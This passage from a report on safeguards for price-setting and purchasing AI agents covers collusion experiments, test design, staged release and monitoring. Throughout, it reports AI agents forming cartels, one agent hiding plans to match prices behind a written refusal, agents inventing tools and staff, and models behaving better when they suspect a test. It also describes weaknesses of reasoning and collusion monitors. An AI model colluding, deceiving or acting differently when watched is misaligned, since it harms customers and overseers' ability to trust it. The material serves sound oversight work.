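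The fixed format seems to have helped more than the checker, and even with both, the smaller model did little better than an equal split. A checker can enforce the rules of a negotiation, but it may still allow a bad offer that follows them, and it would not catch a false claim about a competing quote. When three agents tried to divide five tasks, they reached agreement in one of 24 tries. Albayaydh and Zhao suspect that the task was too hard for a small model and that their own setup had a flaw.

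### Human approval above a threshold

People can't review everything an agent does, so a firm has to choose what they review. Suppose an agent places 950 orders of $100 and 50 orders of $10,000 in a month. If people review only orders above $5,000, they check 5% of the orders but 84% of the spending.

The same approach works less well for prices. If a person must approve any change of more than 5%, an agent can raise a $40 price by 2% a week and reach $55 in about four months without anyone reviewing it. The threshold should therefore apply to the total change since a person last approved the price. As with spending caps, the firm also has to add up orders that an agent has split.

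Firms widely use human approval, and Bichler and colleagues note that software vendors offer designs in which agents prepare price changes for an operator to approve. But Liang and Xu deliberately left human approval out of their experiment, so their results don't show how many bad contracts it would catch. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes overseers that have no stake in the agents' profit and can refer suspicious cases to a person. The proposal draws on how human regulators work and does not show that such overseers would stop collusion between agents.

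Human approval probably works best against overspending and unauthorised payments, because the mistake is visible in the order. It is weaker against collusion, since a manager who sees a profitable price has little reason to object. It comes too late to stop an agent from lying to a supplier during the talks. A firm can limit delays by having a person approve only the final contract, rather than every offer.

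### Market rules with penalties

Every safeguard so far leaves the agent's incentive to collude in place. A marketplace or regulator can change that by making collusion unprofitable. The expected penalty has to be at least as large as the extra profit:

chance of detection × penalty ≥ extra profit from colluding

Each bottle shop gains $225 a week from colluding. If the chance of detection in any week is 25%, the penalty has to be at least $900 to offset that gain on average.

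Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues added such penalties in a third set of 90 runs. Software monitored the firms' public production figures for signs of dividing the market or moving in step. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A firm that kept colluding could lose its right to produce for several rounds, and one that changed its behaviour could regain good standing. The agents saw their own status and their rival's in every round.

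| Result (90 runs each) | No rules | Written rules | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Collusion fell in all six line-ups of models. The software enforced the penalties, issuing 427 fines and taking action in 81 of the 90 runs.

The result may be weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, agents received notices every round explaining how to avoid penalties, including by making both goods, while the written prohibition was a fixed text with no such feedback. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better instructions. Second, the software penalised specialisation and concentration, the same things the researchers used to measure collusion, so agents could improve their score by spreading production over both goods without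 lowering prices much. Profits did fall, but partly because of the fines, so the fall doesn't show how much customers gained.

Garra's experiment helps with the first problem because the agents received no explanation. A hidden rule reduced the profit shown to each agent when prices were above the competitive level, and the deduction grew the longer prices stayed there. DeepSeek's average price fell from 1.73 to 1.51, close to the competitive 1.47, although prices in three of the seven runs were still above the competitive level. The agents' plans contained no clear sign that they knew about the penalty, so lower profits alone can apparently change prices.

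Adding a third seller to the same market lowered prices even more. The new seller chose prices at random around the old competitive level, and the average price of the other two fell to 1.33, below the new competitive price of 1.38. A large buyer could try something similar by inviting another supplier to bid. However, the experiment used only one model and seven runs of each version, and an extra seller makes a market more competitive anyway.

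Outside a simulation, someone has to detect collusion without knowing the competitive price, and false alarms would punish firms that specialise because they can make one product more cheaply. A single firm also can't fine its rivals. It could copy Garra's method by reducing the profit figure it shows its own agent when prices rise too far above cost. But nobody has tested this when only one seller does it, and a rival that kept its prices high might benefit most.

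### The safeguards compared

"Reasoning only" marks safeguards that rest on argument and lack a direct trial.

| Safeguard | Failure addressed | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the goal | Tacit collusion | Garra: average price of 1.73 or 1.40, depending on the wording | The effect differs by model and can push prices too low |
| Written prohibition | Collusion, misconduct | Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues: severe collusion in 44.4% of runs, against 50% without rules | Little effect when breaking the rule pays |
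| Choice of model | Poor bargains, misconduct | Liang and Xu: loss-making contracts in 19.2% of cases with the weakest models and none with the strongest | Rankings date quickly, and rivals' models also matter |
| Closed or monitored channels | Explicit collusion | Agrawal and colleagues: an overseer cut the average price from $90.52 to $86.24 | Pressure for profit cancelled the effect; tacit collusion needs no messages |
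| Private limits kept outside the model | Exploitation | Reasoning only | Offers still give clues |
| Profit check on contracts | Poor bargains | Reasoning only | Needs a good estimate of what the goods are worth |
| Limits on orders and spending | Exploitation, accidental violations | Nandi and colleagues: Sonnet's trades with itself fell to zero | Tested on share trading, where it cut legitimate trades by about 15% |
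| Price cap | Collusion | Anto and Vazquez: GPT-5.4 mini stayed just under the cap | The cap can become the price |
| In-loop review of prices | Collusion | Anto and Vazquez: a veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price | The best form of review depends on the model |
| Checks on negotiation messages | Poor bargains | Albayaydh and Zhao: more consistent results with two small models | Lets through offers that are legal but bad |
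| Human approval above a threshold | Poor bargains, exploitation | Reasoning only | Misses small steps and comes after any lies |
| Market rules with penalties | Collusion | Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues: severe collusion in 5.6% of runs, against 50% without rules | One firm can't impose them, and the gain to customers is unknown |

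## Testing before launch

A safeguard that works with one model can fail with another, so a firm can't rely on published trials to predict how its own agent will behave. It has to test the model, prompt, tools and safeguards together, as it plans to deploy them.

Suppose a manufacturer wants an agent to buy spare parts, placing orders of up to $5,000 without human approval. The calculations for this example also apply to other agents.

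### What a test of one agent misses

The simplest test gives the agent written situations one at a time. This can expose an agent that invents competing quotes, but it is a poor test for collusion, which requires at least two agents. In Andon Labs' June games, Opus 4.8 joined cartels only when Fable 5 invited it, so a team that tested it only against GPT-5.5 would probably have seen no cartels and approved the model.

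Agents on the same side can also behave worse together than alone. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic models wrote software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, with conflicting targets for safety and cost. When nine copies of Mythos Preview shared the work, the share of sepsis cases the software caught was about 59 percentage points lower than when one copy worked alone. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On a different task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, so a good result on one task did not predict a good result on another.

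The agents in these teams tended to stay within their assigned part and ignore problems outside it. Having them review each other's work did not reliably help, but putting one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and giving every agent a written safety specification did. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 12 tasks, with teams meeting business goals better than single agents but following guidelines less closely. Both studies looked at cooperating agents, so they don't show how rivals behave. The findings matter to the manufacturer if it uses one agent to find suppliers, another to negotiate and a third to place orders, because each may assume that another has checked the price.

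In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a 2026 review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson concludes from three incidents that a group of agents can lack safety properties that each member has. Anderson also warns that when one copy of a model goes wrong, others are likely to follow, because copies influence each other and may encounter the same misleading material. If the manufacturer runs 20 purchasing agents, a 1% failure rate might therefore mean most of them failing on the same day rather than a few scattered mistakes.

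### Building the test

Tests should use the agent's production prompt and tools, connected to a copy of the ordering system that can't make real payments. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, Singapore's voluntary guidance, recommends a test environment as close to production as possible, but warns against giving agents access to real systems too early. It also advises testing agents individually and together.

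To test a purchasing agent, other agents play the suppliers. The test team sets each supplier's secret reservation price, so it can calculate what share of the surplus the purchasing agent won. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) offers a public template for this kind of test. In its 160 tasks, buyers and sellers with hidden preferences bargain over price and terms such as delivery speed and returns. The best model scored 42.3 out of 100, and the average score fell by 5.7 points as markets grew from one buyer and one seller to several of each. A test with a single supplier could therefore overstate how well an agent will do with several.

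The simulated suppliers should run on models from several developers. This variety matters even more when simulating a pricing agent's rivals. In Lee's study, Claude and Gemini sellers colluded more with each other than with copies of themselves, while Keppo and colleagues found much less collusion when one seller was a Q-learning program. A firm that tested its agent only against conventional pricing software might therefore wrongly conclude that the agent wouldn't collude.

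The test should include honest suppliers as well as hostile ones, because an agent that rejects everybody would pass every hostile test but be useless. A hostile supplier can plant instructions in a quote, ask for the buyer's budget, claim a certificate it doesn't have, or answer under four names. The team should also have a rival manufacturer write to suggest that neither firm pay more than $90 for a part, once in plain words and once as an invitation to "coordinate".

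How long a test should run depends on the failure it is meant to detect. An agent can leak its limit in its first message, but the sellers in some pricing experiments took dozens of periods to settle at a high price. The manufacturer could use single negotiations to test for leaks and unauthorised orders, and simulate several months of purchasing to look for slower problems. The longer runs should include late deliveries and a supplier that goes bankrupt.

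The team can measure a safeguard's effect by running each scenario twice with the same suppliers, secret prices and events, removing only that safeguard the second time. It should decide what counts as a failure before seeing any results, because it may otherwise be tempted to excuse an awkward case, such as an agent that exaggerated a competing quote by a dollar. If a model grades the transcripts, Anderson's point about shared failures is a reason to choose one from a different developer than the agent's, and a person should check a sample of its grades.

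### How many runs are enough?

In Andon Labs' tests, cartels formed in 9 of 12 runs with Fable 5 and 4 of 12 with Opus 4.8, but chance could have produced this difference. If the two models were equally likely to collude, the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be about 0.10 (Fisher's exact test), which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. If the true rates were 75% and 33%, a team would need at least 22 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

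A clean result is also weaker evidence than it seems. If an agent fails in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that fails 45% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing five independent test runs. Five clean runs are therefore consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 45%, at 95% confidence.

| Runs, all without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
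|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Above about 30 runs, a good shortcut is to divide three by the number of runs.

Comparing two versions of an agent takes more runs than many teams expect. If a safeguard halves a failure rate of 50%, a team needs about 58 runs with the safeguard and 58 without it to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Fisher's test is stricter than the approximation behind this figure and would need about 66 of each. Rarer failures take many more runs, with about 199 of each version needed to detect a fall from 20% to 10% and about 435 to detect a fall from 10% to 5%.

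A comparison using 116 runs, each as long as a simulated year in the vending game, would cost about $94,000 in model fees with GPT-6 Astra or $12,000 with GPT-6 Sol, not counting the cost of any rivals. A firm might therefore use long runs only to test for collusion, and study rare failures with short negotiations.

Running the same scenarios with and without a safeguard can reduce the number of scenarios needed to test it. For paired pass-or-fail results, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where the outcome changed. Suppose the team runs 40 scenarios both ways. The agent fails both times in 10, only without the safeguard in 12, and only with it in 3. If the safeguard had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time. Fisher's test ignores the pairing and gives about 7% for the same data.

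A team that tests many safeguards will find some that seem to work by luck. If ten safeguards do nothing and the team tests each at the usual 0.05 threshold, the chance that at least one appears to work is about 40%, assuming the tests are independent. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies standard corrections for this to every comparison, not just the ones the user chooses to report.

### Rounds are not runs

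A pricing test with five runs of 300 periods produces 1,500 prices, but these are not 1,500 independent pieces of evidence. Once two agents settle on a high price, they may repeat it for the next 200 periods. If r is the correlation between prices in the same run, the data are worth roughly this many independent observations:

(runs × periods) / (1 + (periods − 1) × r)

The 1,500 prices carry about as much information as ten independent observations if r = 0.5, or 49 if r = 0.1. The team usually won't know r in advance, and *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites evidence that pilot studies tend to be too small to estimate it well. It is safer to reduce each run to one result, such as its average price over the last 50 periods or whether a cartel formed, and use the number of runs as the sample size.

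Agents that interact in the same run are not independent observations. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, gave eight copies of a model a short personality questionnaire, let them discuss a budget for 30 rounds, and then repeated the questionnaire. On each of five personality traits, their answers changed by about 0.18 points more than those of copies that had the same background documents but no discussion.

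Copies that spent the 30 rounds writing alone also changed, by about three-quarters as much, and chance could explain the remaining difference. Long activity may therefore change a model even without partners. Whether the cause is interaction or long activity, an agent may respond differently in its thirtieth round than in its first. Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting group counts as one sample. If four simulated sellers form a cartel, the test team has one observation of collusion, not four.

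### Does the agent recognise the test?

The vending games suggested that a model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it would in real use, so even 300 clean runs may prove little. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) links worse behaviour to a model thinking its surroundings are simulated, and better behaviour to it thinking someone is judging its conduct. Most of the models in that investigation considered, in more than half of the trials, whether the online services they used were simulated.

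A model's written output doesn't reliably show whether it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's safety report for Claude Fable 5 includes findings from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute tested Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5. In the institute's main test, Mythos 5 never mentioned that it might be in a test. But when the institute showed it a real work record beside an artificial reproduction and asked which was which, it chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 60% for Opus 4.7 and 50% for guessing. The institute said it therefore couldn't be confident that good behaviour in its tests would carry over to real use.

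Anthropic also tried suppressing the model's internal signals of being tested, and misbehaviour rose modestly. But some unrelated changes it made for comparison had effects of similar size, so this is only moderate evidence that the model behaves better when it suspects a test.

The manufacturer can measure recognition in its own test in a similar way. It can pair real supplier emails with simulated ones and ask the model to pick the real one. With 100 pairs, guessing would almost always produce between 40 and 60 correct answers, so a score of 80 would show that the simulated emails need to be more realistic. The manufacturer can also ask the agent after each run how likely it was that the situation was a test. Anthropic asks this question too, but notes that the answers may overstate suspicion, because a model might not have considered the possibility until asked.

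Some suspicion of being tested is unavoidable, because an invitation to fix prices looks like a test even in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment. The first kind is less damaging to a test if the agent will meet the same tasks in real use, where it would be just as suspicious. The team is responsible for fixing the second kind, for example by replacing simulated suppliers that answer instantly in perfect prose with more realistic ones.

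### Replaying real negotiations

Anthropic found that models showed the least sign of recognizing a test in scenarios it had built from real work sessions. A firm with old negotiations on file can apply the same idea by giving its agent a real exchange up to a certain message and seeing what the agent writes next.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this method at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They replaced the last reply in each with one from an unreleased OpenAI model, counted the bad replies, and later compared the count with what happened after release. The new model classified these replays as tests about as often as it did real conversations. When the frequency of a kind of harmful content changed substantially, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time,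 compared with 54% for a standard set of difficult prompts.

The predicted rates were less accurate, usually within a factor of two to five, and one form of cheating was 21 times as common as predicted. For GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model, though it did better where the rate had changed. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay environment and the real one. The manufacturer would therefore have to restore its price lists and stock records as they were on the day of the original negotiation.

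Replay also works for only one message at a time in a negotiation, because the supplier's next email answered a human buyer and may make no sense as an answer to the agent. Testing single replies can catch a leaked limit, an invented quote or obedience to planted instructions. It can't show whether an agent would drift into collusion over several months. The manufacturer could replay 300 old negotiations at the point where the supplier asked about the budget. One reply from each would give 300 fairly independent results, enough to rule out a leak rate above 1% if no reply leaked the limit.

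*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a variation that replays a real record of an agent's work and adds a test situation at the end. The manufacturer could add a rival's invitation to fix prices to the end of a real email thread.

### Releasing the agent in stages

Testing an agent in real negotiations avoids the problem of realism, but its mistakes cost money. A firm can limit the losses by extending the agent's authority in stages. IMDA recommends a gradual release and gives the example of GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, which first limited AI coding assistants to its own employees, lower-risk systems and built-in tools.

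The manufacturer's plan might look like this:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Result required to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation and replay | Nothing outside the test | No unauthorised order in 300 negotiations; no cartel in 60 long runs; a good share of the surplus from honest suppliers |
| Advice only | Draft messages and recommend orders, which a buyer sends or corrects | 100 real negotiations with no serious fault in the original drafts, and prices at least as good as the buyers' own |
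| Small orders | Order up to $500 at a time and $20,000 a month | 300 orders with no serious fault |
| Wider authority | Order up to $1,500, then up to $5,000 | A person reviews the first orders at each new limit |

In the advice stage, the team should grade the agent's unedited text, because a careful buyer's corrections could hide a bad agent's mistakes. Even then, only the next stage can show how the agent would handle a negotiation after one of its own mistakes goes uncorrected.

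The requirement of 300 small orders comes from comparing savings with losses. Suppose the agent saves 3% on an ordinary order, the average Pactum claims for its software, while a serious fault loses the order's full value. A fault rate of about 3% would then cancel the savings, whether the orders are worth $500 or $5,000. A run of 100 orders without a serious fault only just rules out such a rate, while a run of 300 rules out anything above 1%. Small orders don't change the break-even rate, but they make it cheaper to test whether the agent is below it. If the average order is $200 and the agent places 100 a month, this stage takes three months and puts $60,000 at risk in total.

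If one order goes wrong, the manufacturer would need about 473 orders in total, with no second fault, to rule out a fault rate above 1%. If it changes the agent to fix the problem, it should restart the count, because the earlier orders tested a different agent.

Small orders that go smoothly are also weaker evidence about how large ones will go. A dishonest supplier has little reason to cheat on a $200 order and may behave well until the orders are worth stealing. The plan therefore raises the limit in two steps, and a person reviews the first orders after each increase.

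Each new model needs its own test, since even successive versions can differ as much as Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 did in how they handled cartels. A provider may also change a model without the firm noticing. Zheng and colleagues used two different DeepSeek model names for the two halves of one comparison and had no record of the exact version behind either name. The manufacturer should record the version it tested and, where the provider allows it, keep using that version until it has tested the next one.

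Repeating every test after each small edit would be too slow. IMDA advises firms to decide in advance which changes trigger a review. After a minor change to the prompt, the manufacturer might run 60 negotiations, enough to rule out a fault rate above 5% if none shows a fault, and limit the agent to small orders until they are done. After a change of model, a new payment tool or a new sentence about profit in the prompt, it should repeat the full simulation and return the agent to an advice-only role.

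## What to record and watch during operation

A staged release shows how an agent behaved with one model version, one group of suppliers and one set of rivals, any of which can change later. A supplier may learn which questions get the agent to reveal information it should withhold, or a rival may start using an agent to set prices. The firm therefore needs records to explain past deals, alerts for new problems, and people with the authority to respond.

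### Records that can settle a dispute

Suppose a supplier sends an invoice for $110 for the machine part that the firm values at $100, and says the agent agreed to that price. Before it pays or objects, the firm has to reconstruct the negotiation. Each kind of record fills in a different part:

| Record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Model version, system prompt and safeguard settings at the time | Whether a recent change caused the fault, and whether the firm can reproduce it |
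| Every message in and out, with the time and the sender's account | What the agent promised, and to whom |
| Every offer, stored as a price, quantity and delivery date | Which terms stood when one side accepted |
| The firm's prices and costs, and rivals' visible prices | Whether a price change followed a cost or a rival |
| Tool calls and their results, including blocked ones | What the agent did, whatever it said it had done |
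| The exact text the model received at each step, including its own notes | Which facts the agent had in view |
| Reasoning text, where the provider supplies it | A clue to why the agent accepted $110 |
| Human approvals, edits and overrides, with names | Whether a person saw the deal before it became final |

The text the model received is easy to overlook when deciding what to record. Software often gives the model only part of an agent's history. If the agent tells a supplier that it pays $1.00 for a soda, an invoice for $1.35 proves the statement false, but only a record of the model's input shows whether it included the invoice at the time. The firm may need to improve the agent's access to records if the invoice was missing, or use a different model if it was included. In the second case, the firm may also face a harder legal question about what its agent knew.

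The agent should have no way to edit or delete these records. Without them, a firm would struggle to show that its agent had matched a rival's price independently. This is a reason to keep full records, even though a court can order the firm to hand them over.

### Price signals and cartel screens

Economists look for cartels using statistical tests called screens, which detect price patterns that are more common under collusion than under competition. A screen identifies markets that deserve an investigation, but it can't prove that anyone made an agreement.

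A real retailer can't calculate a collusion index, so it has to compare its prices with its costs, its own past prices, or prices in similar markets. Four patterns are worth watching, and the thresholds given here are only examples. A firm would set its own from the prices it charged before the agent took over.

| Pattern | Why collusion may cause it | Example alarm | Usual false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
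| Margins rise without a cost change | Sellers stop undercutting each other | The margin over the latest supplier price rises 10% in a month | Demand jumps, for example in a heatwave |
| Prices barely vary | Each seller avoids changes that others could mistake for cheating | The price stays the same for six weeks while sales move by a fifth | The firm has printed its prices in a catalogue |
| Cost cuts don't reach customers | Nobody wants to be the first to cut | The price hasn't moved a month after costs fell | The shop is still selling stock it bought at the old cost |
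| Prices quickly match a rival's | A fast response removes the gain from undercutting | The agent follows nine of ten changes by one rival within an hour | Both sellers are reacting to the same cost, or competing hard |

The third pattern needs a benchmark, because even competing sellers may keep part of a cost cut. In the earlier example with two bottle shops, suppose the cost of a bottle falls from $10 to $7. The competitive price falls from $40 to $38, which passes on two-thirds of the saving, and the joint monopoly price falls from $55 to $53.50, which passes on half. A small price cut is therefore weak evidence either way, but a price that doesn't move fits neither case and is worth investigating.

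Quick price matching is the hardest pattern to interpret. Customers gain each time a shop matches a price cut, but fast matching can also discourage shops from cutting prices, as it seems to have done at the German petrol stations. Matching is more suspicious if price cuts have also become rare.

A lack of price matching does not rule out collusion. Lee and Park tested whether each seller's past prices helped to predict the others'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most collusive model they tested with three sellers, yet in a representative market with three Sonnet 4.5 sellers, they found only one of the six possible predictive links. An alarm based only on price matching would have detected very little in that market.

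A chain with many shops can make a better comparison by checking how margins changed in each town after the software took over. A high margin in a one-rival town proves little, because margins are normally higher where there are fewer competitors. A rise that occurs only in towns with rivals is stronger evidence, as in the German petrol study.

Price alarms should also catch prices that are too low. The AI Incident Database's entry on *Andon Labs* lists a case in which an agent running an office vending machine at The Wall Street Journal reportedly set prices to zero and lost more than its budget.

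### A false alarm from a shared cost

Suppose both bottle shops buy from the same factory, which raises its price from $10 to $16. The two shops never communicate and simply compete. The competitive price rises from $40 to $44, and both shops move to it in the same week. Each shop's accounts, however, still value its bottles at the $10 it paid for the old stock:

| Week | Factory's price | Cost in the accounts | Price at both shops | Margin in the accounts | Margin over the factory's current price |
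|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $10 | $40 | $30 | $30 |
| 2 | $16 | $10 | $44 | $34 | $28 |
| 3 | $16 | $16 | $44 | $28 | $28 |

In week 2, one alarm goes off because the recorded margin has risen by 13% with no recorded change in cost, and another because the two shops have raised their prices by the same amount at the same time. Measured against the cost of a new bottle, the margin has fallen.

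If one shop had heard from the factory a few days before the other, it would have raised its price first, and the second shop would have appeared to follow. Lee and Park's test for links between prices assumes that no hidden common cause drives both. That was true in their simulation, where costs never changed, but it isn't true of two shops that share a supplier.

The pricing manager can resolve this alarm in minutes by using the factory's current price instead of the accounts. A later cost cut gives stronger evidence, because if the factory's price returns to $10 and both shops stay at $44, the shared cost no longer explains their price.

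### Messages to rivals

Agents that collude explicitly do so through messages, so the firm should keep every message between its agent and a rival, including any supplier that sells to the firm's customers. The main warning signs are talk of minimum prices, proposals to divide products or customers, and threats of a price war. Opus 5's messages in the July vending games contained all three.

The number of messages is also a signal of collusion, and software can count messages without interpreting their content. Fable 5 emailed other agents far more often than Opus 4.8, which was less collusive. A firm could set an alarm for any message to a rival that mentions a retail price, and for any day with more than five messages to one rival.

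Innocent trade will set off both alerts. A rival that also sells wholesale has to send price lists, and "we can't go below $8" is ordinary bargaining when the rival is quoting for an order. A written refusal to join a cartel also contains most of the words in the proposal, but a lawyer should still see both the proposal and the refusal.

Sellers can also divide a market without discussing it, as some did in Lin and colleagues' experiment, so the firm should check what its agent has stopped selling, or where. If the agent no longer quotes for orders in a district where it used to win a fifth of its business, it may be leaving that district to a rival, or it may have stopped because deliveries there lose money.

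### Claims and promises

Software can extract each factual claim an agent makes to a supplier, such as the price the business pays now or a quote from a competing supplier, and look for the matching invoice or email. It can then flag any claim that the records contradict or don't support. A common false alarm would be a genuine quote that a human buyer received by phone and never entered.

The firm needs good records to check the agent's messages against. In the second phase of its shop experiment, Anthropic gave the agent a customer-relationship system, the software sales departments use to track customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders. Anthropic intended it to help the agent run the shop, but a checker could also compare the agent's messages with the entries in the system.

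Tool records can also expose an agent's false claims about what tools it has. By August 2025, Andon Labs was running seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Its *Safety Report* (2025) describes an agent based on GPT-5 that said it had a script for filling an Amazon shopping cart for a person to approve, though no such tool existed. When a staff member pressed it for details, the agent invented the script's name and a list of inputs. Another agent, asked who made sure prices were fair, made up a pricing team with four named members.

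Most false statements in those deployments seemed unintentional. The correct information had dropped out of the text the model was working from, or the agent had not used a tool to check. A single contradiction is therefore worth investigating, but a pattern of errors that always favour the firm is much more serious.

Promises need a different check, because they can only be broken later. The software can list each promise with its due date, such as "refund by Friday" or "withdraw this product on Monday", and alert a person if no matching payment or action appears by then. The usual false alarm is a refund that an employee paid by hand.

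### Refunds and complaints

TechRepublic reports that across the six Arena games in July, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds and GPT-5.6 Sol paid them $655. GPT-5.6 Sol still won, but on a dashboard that showed only costs, Opus 5's low refunds would have looked like good management.

The share of valid requests that the agent pays is a useful figure to track, as is how long customers wait. A firm might set an alarm for a share that falls from 60% to 30% in a month, or for any request that goes unanswered for two days. Opportunistic customers cause false alarms, because an agent that learned to refuse such attempts would look stricter without treating anyone unfairly. In Andon Labs' deployments, people tried to fool the agents several times a day at most sites.

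A person can tell the two cases apart by deciding a random sample of refused requests each week without seeing the agent's decisions. Complaints should also go to an address the agent doesn't manage, because if it controls the only inbox, the requests it ignores may never be counted.

Andon Labs' agents more often erred in the customer's favour. One based on Claude Sonnet 4 sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of that credit. This would have triggered an alarm on the total value of credits and discounts, but not one on refused refunds.

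### Bargains

On a real deal, a buyer can only estimate a range for its share of the surplus, using competing quotes or what the part should cost to make. It can also track how far below its own valuation each deal closes.

Concessions are easier to measure. Suppose an agent raises its offer for the $100 part from $70 to $96 while the seller comes down from $100 to $96. The agent has given up $26 and the seller $4. A firm could ask a person to review any deal in which its agent concedes more than five times as much as the other side. Agents that deliberately open with a very low offer will trigger this review even when they bargain well.

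Two signs suggest that a buying agent with a $100 limit has revealed it. The first is that the figure appears in outgoing messages, although "100" could also be a quantity. The second is that an unusual share of deals close just under the limit, such as eight of the last 20 within $2 of it, although this could also happen because suppliers' costs have risen close to $100.

To find out whether sellers are following its agent's price limit or have high costs, the firm can lower the limit to $95 in a random half of its negotiations. If deals that used to close at $98 now close at $93, sellers were probably following the limit. If high costs were the reason, more of the negotiations with the lower limit should end without a deal.

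### How well language-model monitors work

Andon Labs' staff could read almost every customer conversation at the seven machines, but the agents also produced reasoning, tool calls and messages to each other. The company therefore added two layers of automated review. Oversight agents read short stretches of messages in real time and reported clear cases of misconduct. The stretches overlapped so that important exchanges weren't cut in half. Every so often, a reasoning model read much longer stretches to look for problems that developed more slowly.

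The oversight agents were cheap to run because they were given so little information, but this also meant they often couldn't tell whether a statement was true. Andon Labs' report gives useful examples of what its system and staff found but no rate of missed cases, so it is better evidence that such monitoring is practical than that it is reliable.

Mistakes still happen under close monitoring. Andon Labs says it monitors every interaction at Andon Market, its San Francisco shop with an AI manager, according to Blooloop. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry with an AI-written summary in a register of AI incidents, records that the manager made false statements about its actions and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

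OpenAI has published experience on a far larger scale. LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026) describes how OpenAI uses its GPT-5.4 Thinking model to review its internal coding agents' sessions within 30 minutes after they end and grade any problem by severity. The monitor reads messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs, and less than 0.1% of traffic goes unmonitored, according to IT Brief UK. In about five months it reviewed tens of millions of sessions. Around 1,000 conversations produced moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's deliberate tests, and none reached the highest severity level.

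A few people can handle a thousand alerts in five months. OpenAI also reports that the monitor finds more than its employees do, but this is weak evidence of how much the monitor misses, because employees notice only a fraction of what agents do. In coding, a tool call that bypasses a security control is wrong in itself, whereas in commerce a price of $44 may be innocent or collusive.

Collusion monitors can raise too many alarms. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, found that a language model reading every seller's messages flagged nine of ten simulated markets that the experiment labelled free of collusion, because sellers there talked openly about price floors. Whether these were false alarms depends partly on the label. No seller had instructions to collude, but a real firm would want to know that its agent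 was discussing price floors with rivals. Still, the monitor clearly failed to distinguish the markets labelled collusive from those labelled free of collusion.

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when misconduct is rare. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 messages a month and five are improper. A monitor that catches 90% of improper messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about 104 alarms, and only about one in 23 will be genuine. A person who has to read all of them may soon stop reading carefully.

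A firm should therefore test its monitor on innocent cases that resemble guilty ones. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) does this for groups of agents that vote on a decision. Its test cases include agents that are told to collude but refuse, agents that coordinate honestly in private, and groups that are openly pushed towards the same choice by costs. A retailer could use a refused invitation to collude, a genuine wholesale negotiation, and the factory's price rise.

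The same work distinguishes monitors that count every attempt at collusion from those that count only successful collusion. A firm should count every attempt, since an agent may try again after a rival rejects its proposal. The work also distinguishes alarms raised before a decision from those raised after it. Earlier alarms are harder to get right, but they leave the firm with less to undo.

### What reasoning text adds

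Reasoning text has revealed misconduct that was not visible in the messages alone. Fable 5 refused in writing to join a cartel, but its reasoning showed that it then planned to match its rivals' prices. Andon Labs also quotes the model calling another plan "technically collusion" before going ahead with it.

Lee and Park found a similar openness in pricing agents. They classified each round's reasoning as competitive, cooperative or neutral by its wording, then compared it with the price the agent set. Reasoning and price matched most closely in the most collusive models, so a reviewer could have spotted their coordination by reading the reasoning. The match was weaker for GPT-5.

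Reasoning that shows no sign of wrongdoing is much weaker evidence. Lee and Park cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, in which reasoning models that had used a planted hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that monitoring can fail even on tasks where the model needs to write out its reasoning, though it studied only harmless behaviour. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that readable and accurate reasoning helps only if the monitor can use it to detect the harm.

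A deploying firm may also have little reasoning to read. Some models Andon Labs used produced only tool calls unless told otherwise, so it instructed all its reasoning models to summarize their thinking. These summaries are worth keeping, but they are less detailed than the reasoning itself.

### What a single firm can't see

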